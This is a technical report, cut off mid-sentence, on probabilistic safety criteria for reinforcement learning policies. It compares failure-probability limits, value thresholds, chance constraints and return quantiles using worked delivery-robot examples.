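# Safety Criteria for Reinforcement Learning Policies: Failure Probabilities and Value Thresholds

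## Policies, returns and the parts of a safety criterion

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and picks an action. The environment then produces a new situation and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. Researchers have used the method for games, robots, data centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Before anyone lets a policy run a real robot, they will want to know whether it is safe enough. A safety criterion is a test of this that a policy passes or fails. Most criteria require some quantity to stay on the right side of a threshold, except with a small allowed probability.

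Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found four senses of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and a way for humans to intervene. Threshold criteria address only the first two. They take the reward and the list of bad states as given, so a policy can meet them and still pursue the wrong goal if the reward is badly written.

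### Returns are random and values are averages

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state for every state s and action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The probabilities exist even if no one knows them, and in reinforcement learning the agent usually doesn't know them and has to learn from the runs it experiences.

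A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. An agent that follows π from some starting state collects a series of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and their total is the return of that run, G. Some tasks have no natural end, and then the total could grow without limit. The standard remedy is to discount later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) interpret the average discounted return as equal, up to a constant factor, to the average undiscounted total reward over a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ.

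The return is a random quantity. The same policy, started twice from the same state, can collect two quite different totals. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) lists three sources of this randomness: the policy's own random choice of actions, the transitions between states, and the rewards. The value of a policy is the average over all of them:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s and follow π]

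For a given MDP, policy and starting state s, the value is a fixed number. The optimal value, V*(s), is the highest value that any policy attains from s.

Most reinforcement learning aims at a high value and ignores everything else about the distribution of returns. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that algorithms should learn the whole distribution, for reasons beyond avoiding risk. The distribution matters for safety because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, two actions can have the same expected return and very different risks. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reprint a small example by Matthias Heger in which two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. Their worst returns are 44 and 310 respectively.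 Maximising value therefore selects the first policy, which gains one point on average but has a worst return 266 points lower.

The literature uses "return" and "value" inconsistently. García and Fernández formally define "return" as the expected cumulative reward, which other authors call the value, but later write of "the expectation of the return". Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, keep the two apart but call the value "performance". From here on, "return" means the random total reward of one run, and "value" means its average.

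### Three routes for a delivery robot

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a site, and its only decision is which of three routes to take. The return of a run is higher for a faster delivery and lower if there is damage. On the Short route, the robot succeeds with probability 0.95, for a return of 10, and otherwise crashes, for a return of −40. The Medium route is slower, so a successful run returns 7, but the crash probability is only 0.01. The Long route is the slowest, but the robot never crashes on it and the return is always 5.

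The values follow directly:

- Short: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) = 7.5
- Medium: 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × (−40) = 6.53
- Long: 5

The optimal value is therefore 7.5. A policy may also pick a route at random, but its value is then an average of the three numbers above and cannot exceed the largest of them. Each run on the Short route returns either 10 or −40, and 7.5 is the average return over many runs.

### The general form and its four choices

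Most of the criteria in this field are instances of one inequality:

Pr(X ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ

The inequality requires the quantity X to reach the threshold b with probability at least 1 − δ. It becomes a definite requirement only after someone specifies what X is, where b comes from, what the probability ranges over, and how large δ may be.

X can record whether a run avoids a bad state, with X equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and b equal to 1. Paternain and colleagues use a criterion of this type when they call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the run stays inside a chosen set of safe states. X can also be the return of a run. Some authors count costs instead of rewards, which reverses the inequality. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, for example, write P(total cost > η) ≤ ε, which is the same requirement with the sign flipped and different letters. Finally, X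 can be the value V^π. In a known MDP the value is not random, so the probability that it reaches b is either 0 or 1, δ has no effect, and the criterion reduces to V^π ≥ b.

The threshold b is set using a reference value. The simplest is a fixed number such as 0, and common alternatives are the value of the policy now in use and the optimal value. A threshold based on the optimal value changes whenever that value changes. If b is V* − 1, the Long route falls below the threshold, but it would meet the threshold if the other two routes were closed, even though its own value would be the same. García and Fernández list the correct choice of threshold first among the difficulties with constrained criteria.

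The allowed probability δ depends on how much risk people will accept, and small changes in it can reverse whether a policy passes. If the return must be at least 0, all three routes pass at δ = 0.05, Short fails at δ = 0.02, and Medium fails as well at δ = 0.005. At δ = 0 the requirement has to hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, and again only Long passes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that almost-sure constraints usually give a higher level of safety and a lower reward. In the robot example, the route that is guaranteed not to crash has a value 2.5 points below that of the best route.

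The choice of what the probability ranges over causes the most confusion, and we discuss it separately below. For now, we assume that the engineers know all the robot's probabilities exactly, so the only uncertainty comes from chance within each run.

We can apply two criteria to the three routes. The first requires the return to be at least 0 with probability 0.98. The second requires the value to be within 1 of the optimum, so V^π must be at least 6.5.

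| Route | Pr(return ≥ 0) | Value | Return at least 0 with probability 0.98 | Value within 1 of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.95 | 7.5 | fails | passes |
| Medium | 0.99 | 6.53 | passes | passes |
| Long | 1 | 5 | passes | fails |

Short is the best possible policy by the second criterion, but it is the only one that fails the first, because it crashes too often. Long is the safest route in the ordinary sense, but it fails the second criterion because it gives up too much average return. So neither criterion implies the other, and a proof that a policy meets one is no evidence that it meets the other. Someone who cares about both crashes and return has to impose both criteria, and only Medium meets them.

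The second criterion, a value threshold, rules out policies that perform badly on average. With these numbers it rejects the route that never crashes, so one might doubt that it is a safety criterion. But for an advertising system or a warehouse scheduler, poor average performance may be the only kind of harm anyone has in mind. Thomas and colleagues, who tested their method on a digital marketing problem among others, use "safety" in this sense.

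The example also leaves out a weakness of the first criterion. Only a crash gives a negative return here, so every run with a return of at least 0 is also a run without a crash, and vice versa. In a larger problem, a robot might collect enough reward before a crash to end above zero, and that run would meet the return requirement despite the crash.

García and Fernández sorted the objectives in use by 2015 into worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained criteria, with a remainder that includes measures from finance such as value-at-risk. The criteria in this report descend from the constrained group. Under a worst-case criterion, the best policy is the one whose worst return is highest. Long is best by this criterion because its worst return is 5, against −40 for the others. It would still be best if Medium crashed only once in a billion runs, which is why many people find the criterion too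 cautious. A risk-sensitive criterion subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return. If the penalty is β times the crash probability, Short is best for β below about 24, Medium between there and 153, and Long above that, so the choice depends on a weight that few people could set with confidence. Paternain and colleagues object that tuning this balance by hand takes time and expert knowledge. A constrained criterion sets an explicit limit and maximises the expected return among the policies that respect it. The general form above supplies such limits, and it can also be used without maximisation to test a finished policy. The constrained approach has since become the prevalent one, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), and Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways of writing the constraint.

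### Chance in the environment and error from limited data

Medium passes the value criterion by 0.03. If its crash probability were 0.011 instead of 0.010, its value would be 6.48 and it would fail. Distinguishing those two probabilities by experiment would take tens of thousands of runs. In practice, engineers do not know the exact probabilities, so they face a second kind of uncertainty, which behaves quite differently from the first.

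Suppose the engineers test the Short route with 20 runs. The probability that none of them ends in a crash is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. In that case, their data show an average return of 10 and no crashes. If they approve any route that completes a fixed number of runs without a crash, they can reduce the probability of wrongly approving Short by requiring more runs. With 59 runs, that probability falls just below 0.05. The extra testing does not change Short's crash rate, which is still one in 20 runs on average.

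The allowed failure probability, δ, is the largest acceptable probability, over chance in the environment, that a run of the policy fails. The approval error, α, is the largest acceptable probability, over the data collected, of approving a policy that does not meet the criterion. More data allow a smaller α, but only a different policy or environment can lower the probability of a crash. The complete requirement for the robot's engineers is that the probability that they approve a route with Pr(return ≥ 0) below 1 − δ is at most α.

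Papers use the letter δ for both. In the work of Paternain and colleagues, δ limits the probability that a run leaves the safe set, which is the sense used here. In the work of Thomas and colleagues, the user picks a lower bound on performance and a number δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the bound with probability at most δ, so δ is the approval error. With a performance bound of 6.5 and enough data, Short could pass the second type of test at δ = 0.001, because its value is 7.5. A reader who took that δ for a limit on crashes would expect one crash in a thousand runs, but Short would crash in about fifty.

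When Thomas and colleagues call a policy safe, they are reporting how confident they can be about it given the data, and they warn readers not to take the word as a description of the policy itself. A crash probability of 0.05, by contrast, is a property of the Short route and the site it crosses, and does not depend on anyone's beliefs.

Uncertainty from limited data can also enter the inequality as a probability over the policy's value. García and Fernández describe a chance constraint, P(E(R) ≥ α) ≥ 1 − ε, which requires the *expected* return to reach a threshold with high probability. The expected return is a fixed number for any given MDP, so the probability comes from not knowing the MDP. Suppose the engineers think it 80% likely that Short's crash probability is 0.05 and 20% likely that it is 0.10. Short's value is 7.5 in the first case and 5 in the second, so for them it reaches 6.5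 with probability 0.8. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction in general terms, treating the return as random because of chance in the environment and the value as random only because of uncertainty about the MDP. As the engineers gather evidence, their distribution over the value narrows towards a single number, but the return can still be either 10 or −40 however much they learn.

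The table lists the notation used in four of these works. The last column shows what to check first when reading a new paper.

| Work | What must hold | Letter for the allowed probability | What the probability ranges over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternain and colleagues | the run stays in the safe set | δ | chance in the environment |
| Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez | total cost is at most η | ε | chance in the environment |
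| García and Fernández, chance constraint | expected return is at least α | ε | uncertainty about the MDP |
| Thomas and colleagues | performance of the returned policy is at least ρ₋ | δ | the data collected |

Like δ, α means different things in different papers. García and Fernández use it for a threshold in their chance constraint, while Thomas and colleagues use it for the weight in their blend of an old policy and a new one.

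## Limiting the probability of reaching a bad state

The most direct safety criterion for the delivery robot limits how often it crashes. Paternain and colleagues write their requirement for a (1 − δ)-safe policy π as

Pr(s_t ∈ S₀ for every t ≥ 0 | π) ≥ 1 − δ

where s_t is the state at step t and S₀ is the set of safe states. Every state outside S₀ is a bad state, and a single visit to one, at any step, makes the whole run a failure.

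Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined the risk of a state under a policy as the probability that a run from that state ever enters an "error state". They then looked for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stays below a user's limit. Most work on risk at the time dealt with the spread of the return or its worst outcomes. Geibel and Wysotzki thought this unsuitable for something like a chemical plant, where the return represents the plant's yield and an explosion may kill people. A large negative reward for exploding would teach the agent to avoid it, but nobody would know how probable an explosion remained. They applied their method to a tank that feeds a distillation column, whose level and concentrations had to stay within limits throughout a run with a stated probability. Engineers already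 called this kind of requirement a chance constraint.

Geibel and Wysotzki also credit Fulkerson, Littman and Keim, who in 1998 sketched a complementary idea for planning problems, a lower limit on the probability of reaching a goal. The two limits differ for runs that reach neither a goal nor an error state. A robot that never leaves its dock is (1 − δ)-safe for every δ, so authors who limit the probability of reaching an error state nearly always aim for a high value as well. This criterion is still in use. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) build it into a training method, which they ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and stress that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected total cost.

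### Each step and the whole run

Paternain and colleagues contrast their definition with a weaker one that requires Pr(s_t ∈ S₀) ≥ 1 − δ for each step t separately. Suppose a warehouse robot hits a shelf with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the other steps, and carries on afterwards. It is in a safe state with probability 0.99 at each step, so it meets the weaker requirement with δ = 0.01. But the probability that it hits a shelf at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63.

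The 63% figure assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, a per-step probability of 0.01 is consistent with a whole-run probability anywhere from 1% to 100%. If one robot in a hundred has a broken sensor and touches a shelf at every step, while the others never touch one, the per-step probability is 0.01 and only 1% of runs fail. If every robot instead touches a shelf exactly once, at a step drawn at random from the 100, the per-step probability is still 0.01, but every run fails.

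The last case is the worst possible one, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) uses it to turn a per-step guarantee into one for the whole run. Keeping the risk at each step below δ/N is enough to keep the failure probability over N steps below δ. For 100 steps and δ = 0.01, the per-step limit is one in ten thousand. The rule doesn't assume that the steps are independent, but it can be far too strict. It would reject the robots with the occasional broken sensor, although 99% of their runs have no failures.

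If bad states are permanent, the per-step and whole-run definitions are equivalent. For example, if a robot that crashes stays crashed, it can be in a safe state at the last step only if it never crashed, so the per-step requirement at that step covers the whole run. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* that any problem can be put in this form by adding one bit to the state to record whether the run has visited a bad state.

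Another per-step requirement can allow a high total risk even when failures are permanent. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) describes "stagewise" constraints, which limit only the risk at the next state, given the current one. If an agent that hasn't crashed yet has a 1% chance of crashing at each step, it will crash in 63% of 100-step runs, whether or not crashes are permanent.

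### How long a run lasts

The failure probability of a fixed policy can only grow as runs get longer, so a value of δ means little unless a run is defined. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) gives a finite-horizon version of the (1 − δ)-safe definition, with a fixed last step T. If a run is one delivery and δ is 0.01, a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day may crash about 180 times a year and still meet the criterion. If δ is meant to limit the probability of a crash over a year of operation, the run should be defined as a year.

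Many tasks have an indefinite horizon, which means that nobody knows in advance when a run will end. A robot's run, for example, ends when it arrives or crashes. Geibel and Wysotzki study this case, where both error states and harmless end states stop the run. Speed then affects safety, because each extra step adds a chance of failure. With a 1% risk at each step, a policy that needs 10 steps to arrive fails in just under 10% of runs, and one that needs 100 steps fails in 63%.

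Over an infinite horizon, a policy cannot meet any failure bound δ below 1 if the risk at each step is at least some fixed p > 0, whatever the state. The probability of surviving n steps is then at most (1 − p)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so failure is certain in the long run. A smaller p only delays it. At a risk of one in a million per step, half of all runs have failed after about 693,000 steps.

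An infinite-horizon guarantee therefore requires the risk per step to fall towards zero. Cordiano and colleagues write the failure probability as a sum over t of the probability that the first violation occurs at step t, which must not exceed δ. If the risk is 0.01 at the first step and halves at each later one, the sum stays below 0.02. A slower decline may not be enough. If the risk at step t is 0.01/t, failure is still certain eventually, although this concern is rather theoretical because it takes roughly 10³⁰ steps for half the runs to fail.

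The risk usually fades only if the agent can reach a region where it can stay safe. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider systems that move continuously under independent random disturbances of limited size. They prove that some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe for ever if and only if the safe set contains a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. For the delivery robot, a charging dock might be such a region. Tkachev and Abate (2012) had earlier studied the role of these regions, which they call absorbing sets, in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*. A theorem in the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states that if a closed and bounded safe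 set contains no absorbing set, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every state. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends the result to systems with a choice of actions, where even the safest policy needs a region in which it can keep the system.

These theorems also simplify the calculation. Tkachev and Abate note that the error of existing numerical methods grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the methods cannot handle an infinite run directly. Once the engineers have found an absorbing region, they only need the probability that the robot reaches it within a finite time without failing on the way. Wu and colleagues build their certification procedure on this split. (In their notation ε is the allowed failure probability, and δ is the approval error, called α here.)

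### When no policy qualifies

The minimal failure probability of a state is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy attains from there:

p_min(s) = min over π of Pr(reach a bad state | start in s and follow π)

The delivery robot's minimal failure probability, p_min, is 0 because the Long route never leads to a crash. If a flood closes that route, p_min rises to 0.01. If the Medium route closes too, p_min rises to 0.05, and no policy meets the criterion at δ = 0.02. In general, the problem is called feasible if some policy meets the criterion, which is true exactly when p_min at the starting state is at most δ.

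Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm maximises a weighted value minus the risk, and it also tests whether the risk limit can be met. It starts with a weight of zero on the value, so the agent first learns an approximately minimum-risk policy. If even this policy exceeds the limit, the search can stop. Otherwise the algorithm raises the weight in small steps until the risk of some relevant state crosses the limit. Schmid and colleagues likewise recommend computing the safest policy first.

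More training cannot lower p_min, which depends only on the environment and the available actions. The engineers can accept a larger δ, alter the site or give the robot another action. Often the useful action to add is staying in the dock, which brings p_min back to 0 but leaves the delivery undone. So whether a problem is feasible may depend on whether the robot's available actions include refusing the task.

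An agent can't always refuse to act. A car that is already skidding has to do something, even if every option carries a risk above δ. For such cases, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose that in every state the agent take the highest-value action among those that meet the limit or, if none do, the least unsafe action. This rule always yields an action, but a policy that follows it can still exceed the limit. On a dangerous enough site, a robot may follow the rule perfectly and crash in half its runs. Its operator can therefore infer little about the crash rate from the robot's compliance without also knowing how often it has to fall back on the least unsafe action.

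### Safe from the start or safe in every state

A failure probability measured from the starting state averages over everything that may happen later in the run. With δ = 0.02, the whole-run criterion allows a policy that leads the robot to a loading ramp in 4% of runs and crashes in half of those, as long as it never fails otherwise. Someone who works beside the ramp might want the limit to hold from there as well.

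Lee and colleagues require safety in every state for this reason. For a fixed policy π, they divide all states by their failure probability:

- safe states: Pr(reach a bad state | s, π) ≤ δ
- unsafe states: Pr(reach a bad state | s, π) > δ

S₀ contains the states that are acceptable in themselves, whereas Lee and colleagues call a state safe or unsafe based on what is likely to follow. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, so it is still in S₀, but its state is unsafe under any policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction for deterministic systems, between a safe set and a "feasible set" that depends on the policy.

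The car example also shows that a policy cannot be required to be safe in every state. Some states have a p_min close to 1, so no policy can make them safe. In such states, Lee and colleagues fall back to the least unsafe action. Geibel and Wysotzki instead let the user choose the states in which the limit must hold, which may be a single starting state or every state that is not an error state.

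They tried the stricter option in a grid of 36 cells, with 11 error cells along two edges and two goal cells, one of them next to the error cells. Each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, and the risk limit was 0.13. The minimum-risk policy met the limit in all 25 cells outside the error region, with an average value of 0.442. The policy that maximised value averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two cells near the edge. If the limit had applied only to a starting cell in the safer part of the grid, exceeding it in those two cells would not by itself have violated the constraint. The learning algorithm settled on a policy between the two that met the limit in all 25 cells.

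The division of states depends on the policy, so an agent that changes its policy as it learns can keep switching between policies without settling. Lee and colleagues show this with a small example in which the agent chooses between left and right. Left ends the run sooner, so it always has the higher value, but a failure state lies on that side. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.85. Always going left fails with probability 0.89, which exceeds the limit, and always going right fails with probability 0.59. An agent that currently goes right calculates that going left once and then returning to its usual policy would fail with probability 0.82. That is below the limit, so it switches to left. It then finds that its actual risk is 0.89 and switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. The proposed remedy is to remember past checks and exclude any action that has ever exceeded the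 limit, so that the agent settles on right.

### Allowing no failures at all

Some of the complications above disappear when δ = 0. A policy with no risk at any step has no risk over the whole run, even an infinite one, because the risks at each step sum to zero. In an MDP with finitely many states, the engineers need to know only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. The conversion into a limit on expected cost, which Chen and colleagues find stricter than the original criterion when δ > 0, also becomes exact.

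Limiting the probability of reaching a bad state lowers the achievable value, but allowing a small risk can recover most of the loss. For the delivery robot, raising δ from 0 to 0.01 allows the Medium route and adds 1.53 points of value. At δ = 0.02, the best policy takes the Short route in a quarter of runs and the Medium route in the rest, which gives a crash probability of exactly 0.02 and a value of 6.77, only 0.24 more than at δ = 0.01.

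When every action carries some risk, p_min is above 0 and no policy can satisfy δ = 0. Airaldi and colleagues consider this generally true of systems with random disturbances, unless the disturbances have a known maximum size. Whether they have one is partly a modeling choice. If engineers model wind gusts with a normal distribution, gusts of any strength are possible in the model, and no drone can be perfectly safe. If they cut the distribution off at some wind speed, δ = 0 may become achievable, but the guarantee then depends on no stronger gust ever occurring. Chen and colleagues say that ideally every trajectory would be safe, and note that a single collision is unacceptable in autonomous driving, but they settle for a high probability of safety because they consider the ideal too ambitious.

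The fallback rule of Lee and colleagues still selects an action when the limit is zero and every action carries some risk, but the result is unattractive. No action meets the limit, so the agent always takes the least unsafe one and uses value only to break ties. A robot following this rule would accept an hour's detour to cut its crash probability from 10 in a billion to 9 in a billion.

### Degrees of harm

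This criterion measures only whether a run enters a bad state, not how severe the failure is. If every collision lies outside S₀, a scratched bumper counts the same as an injured pedestrian. Further violations after the first also make no difference to the constraint, so in the tank problem, Geibel and Wysotzki let the controller ignore the limits once it had broken them. Training this way gives a policy no incentive to limit the damage after something has gone wrong.

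A safety criterion can impose several limits at once. Paternain and colleagues allow a list of safe sets, each with its own allowed probability δ of leaving it. For a robot, the limits might be 0.05 for any contact, 0.001 for contact at speed and 0.00001 for an injury. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) instead gives each type of cost a budget for the whole run and an allowed probability of exceeding it. With enough levels, such a list can describe the acceptable distribution of harm as finely as needed.

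Setting a separate limit for each type of harm makes the criterion harder to satisfy and much harder to check. Even if some policy meets each limit, there may be no policy that meets them all. The most serious harms also have the lowest limits, which take the most data to check. At 95% confidence, 59 runs without a crash are enough to check a limit of 0.05 on crashes, but a limit of 0.00001 on injuries takes about 300,000 runs without an injury.

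Some harms can't be identified from any single state. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit, and labels whole or partial trajectories as unsafe instead of states. Another solution is to include the running average in the state, which makes the state space larger.

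The severity of a failure also affects whether an agent should be free to use all of its permitted failure probability. Schmid and colleagues compare an office that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer with an aeroplane that crashes. Occasionally letting the office get too warm is reasonable if it lowers the energy bill. The fuel an aeroplane saves by crashing is irrelevant, but the usual objective counts it as a saving because it averages the cost over all runs. In their simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery because doing so had a low cost, and otherwise took a long, safe route. Its successful runs had an average cost of 21.8, compared with 19.7 for a policy that minimised the cost of successful runs only.

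Their second example has two actions. The first costs nothing and always fails, while the second costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 0.25, the lowest-cost policy under the usual objective is to choose between them by tossing a coin, so the agent deliberately fails in half its runs. If only the cost of successful runs counts, always choosing the second action becomes optimal, with a success probability of 0.5, but tossing the coin remains optimal too. The change therefore removes the incentive to fail deliberately but doesn't favour policies that are safer than the limit requires.

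## Limiting the probability of a low return

A run can fail without ever entering a bad state. A driver on the way to the airport may use only perfectly good roads and still miss the flight, because the whole trip took too long. Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to motivate a criterion on the total reward of a run. With G for the return, it requires

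Pr(G ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ

For costs, the inequality inside the probability is reversed, and the total cost C has to stay within a budget B:

Pr(C ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability here ranges over chance during the run, not over uncertainty about the MDP.

A budget of this kind differs from a limit on expected cost. Haase and Kiefer (2014) point out in *The Odds of Staying on Budget* that someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for the bus, even if the bus is faster on average.

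### Thresholds and quantiles

For a given policy, let q_δ be the largest number that the return reaches with probability at least 1 − δ:

q_δ = max{x : Pr(G ≥ x) ≥ 1 − δ}

The number q_δ is a δ-quantile of the return. In finance it is called value-at-risk, usually with the sign reversed so that it measures a loss. The criterion holds exactly when q_δ ≥ b. If the return reaches b with probability at least 1 − δ, then b is in the set, so q_δ, the largest number in the set, is at least b. Conversely, if q_δ ≥ b, every run that reaches q_δ also reaches b, so the return reaches b with probability at least 1 − δ.

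For the delivery robot at δ = 0.02, the quantile is −40 on the Short route, 7 on the Medium route and 5 on the Long route. A small change in a probability can cause a large change in the quantile. At δ = 0.05, Short's quantile is 10, but if its crash probability were 0.051 instead of 0.05, the quantile would drop to −40, while the value would fall by only 0.05.

*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) distinguishes two optimisation problems based on this inequality. The threshold problem is to find the highest probability of reaching a fixed b, and the value-at-risk problem is to find the highest b that can be reached with a fixed probability. For costs, the second problem is to find the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. Haase and Kiefer show that binary search can find this budget with a modest number of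 checks, each testing whether a particular budget suffices.

### Three problems with the same threshold

Once b is fixed, there are still three different things one might ask of a policy.

Xu and Mannor study the policy that maximises Pr(G ≥ b), an objective that ignores how far a return lies above or below b. In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) instead maximise the expected return among the policies with Pr(G ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ. They call this problem "expectation optimization with probabilistic guarantee" (EOPG). In *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017) had earlier studied a stricter version, guaranteed payoff optimisation, which maximises the expected return among the policies for which every possible run has a return of at least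 b.

The delivery robot's best policy depends on the problem and on b:

| Threshold b | Highest probability of reaching b | EOPG with δ = 0.02 | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Long (probability 1) | Short in a quarter of runs, otherwise Medium | Long |
| 6 | Medium (0.99) | Short in a quarter of runs, otherwise Medium | no policy qualifies |
| 8 | Short (0.95) | no policy qualifies | no policy qualifies |

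The first column of results shows that maximising the probability of reaching a target b can favour risky routes when b is high. Raising b from 0 to 8 moves the robot from the route that never crashes to the one that crashes most, because only a successful run on the Short route returns more than 7. EOPG and the guaranteed payoff problem are safer in this respect because an unrealistic threshold makes them infeasible, so the engineers learn that the threshold is too high.

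### Why the reward so far can matter

A policy can maximise the value of an ordinary MDP using only the current state. This is no longer true with a threshold on the return, as Xu and Mannor show with a two-step example. In the first step, the agent has no choice and receives +1 or −1, each with probability 0.5. In the second, it chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky one with reward +1 or −2, again with probability 0.5 each. The goal is a total reward of at least 0.

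- Always choosing the safe action gives a total of +1 or −1, so the agent succeeds with probability 0.5.
- Always choosing the risky action gives +2, −1, 0 or −3, each with probability 0.25, so the agent again succeeds with probability 0.5.
- Choosing the safe action after +1 and the risky action after −1 succeeds for certain in the first case and half the time in the second, which makes 0.75 overall.

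In both cases the agent chooses from the same state, and only the reward collected so far differs. The risky action loses half a point on average, so a policy that maximised value would never take it. It becomes worthwhile after a reward of −1 because the safe action is then certain to miss the target.

Haase and Kiefer find this a little counter-intuitive when all costs are positive, since one might expect a good policy always to prefer the smaller cost. Their own example has the same structure, with a budget of 5. If the agent has spent 1 so far, it should take an action that costs exactly 3. If it has spent 3, it should instead take an action that costs either 1 or 6 at random, even though that costs more on average.

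The remedy is to add the reward collected so far, c, to the state s, which gives a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, c). If an action leads from s to s′ with reward r in the old MDP, it leads from (s, c) to (s′, c + r) with the same probability in the new one. The new MDP gives no reward until the end of the run, when it gives 1 if c ≥ b and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected reward in the new MDP is therefore its probability of finishing with a total of at least b in the old one, and standard methods can maximise it. The pair contains everything about the past that matters for the objective, so the Markov property holds again and a policy needs no further memory. In the example, the state before the choice splits into two, one with a total of +1 and one with −1, and the policy can pick a different action in each.

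The 2018 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues uses the same construction, with the time step added. A final state counts as bad if its total is below b, so the return criterion becomes a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state in the larger MDP. Engineers can check whether any policy qualifies by comparing the minimal failure probability in that MDP with the limit. In the two-step example, this minimum is 0.25.

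An agent that keeps track of its total may behave in ways its designers did not intend. If b = 0 and a delivery robot has already collected 50 points, the criterion gives it no reason to avoid a crash that loses 40 points. Once the robot can no longer reach b, the criterion gives it no reason to limit further losses. EOPG still discourages losses in both cases because it also counts the expected return, but no more strongly than it would without the criterion.

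### Finding the policies

Solving the enlarged MDP gives exact answers to all of these problems when rewards are whole numbers and the number of steps is fixed. Xu and Mannor extend the method to other rewards by rounding them down to a grid. For any chosen ε, the resulting policy is at least as likely to reach b as any other policy is to reach b + ε.

*Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (Corlay and Sibel, 2023) presents an algorithm meant to avoid the larger state space. The algorithm keeps an approximate distribution of the future return for each state and picks the action with the highest probability of a return above b. The test case is a robot that collects cans. When its battery is low, the robot can wait, for a reward of 0.4 per step, or search, for a reward of 0.9 with probability 0.8 and otherwise −1, because someone has to rescue it. With a discount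 factor of 0.8, always searching has an expected return of 3.18, while waiting forever always returns exactly 2. The algorithm chose to wait for b = 1.8 and to search for b = 2.2.

The second answer is not the best possible, because the algorithm compares the future return with the same b at every step. Suppose the robot searches once and succeeds. If it waits from then on, its return is certain to be 0.9 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5, which is above 2.2. If it keeps searching, its return may still fall below 2.2. So a robot that takes its first reward into account can do better than the algorithm's policy.

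EOPG uses two numbers from the end of each run of the enlarged MDP. The first is the total, and the second is 1 if the total reached b and 0 otherwise. Xu and Mannor maximise the average of the first while keeping the average of the second at least 1 − δ. This is a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve. The best policy may have to randomise, as the delivery robot's does at b = 0 and δ = 0.02. When the goal is only to maximise the probability of reaching b, randomising never helps, because a random policy's probability is an average over deterministic policies, and one of those must do at least as well.

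Chatterjee and colleagues worked with partially observable MDPs, or POMDPs, in which the agent receives observations but doesn't see the state itself. They first show that an infinite discounted run can be cut off once later rewards can no longer change the total by much. With γ = 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, 117 steps are enough. Their algorithm, RAMCP, then repeats the following steps:

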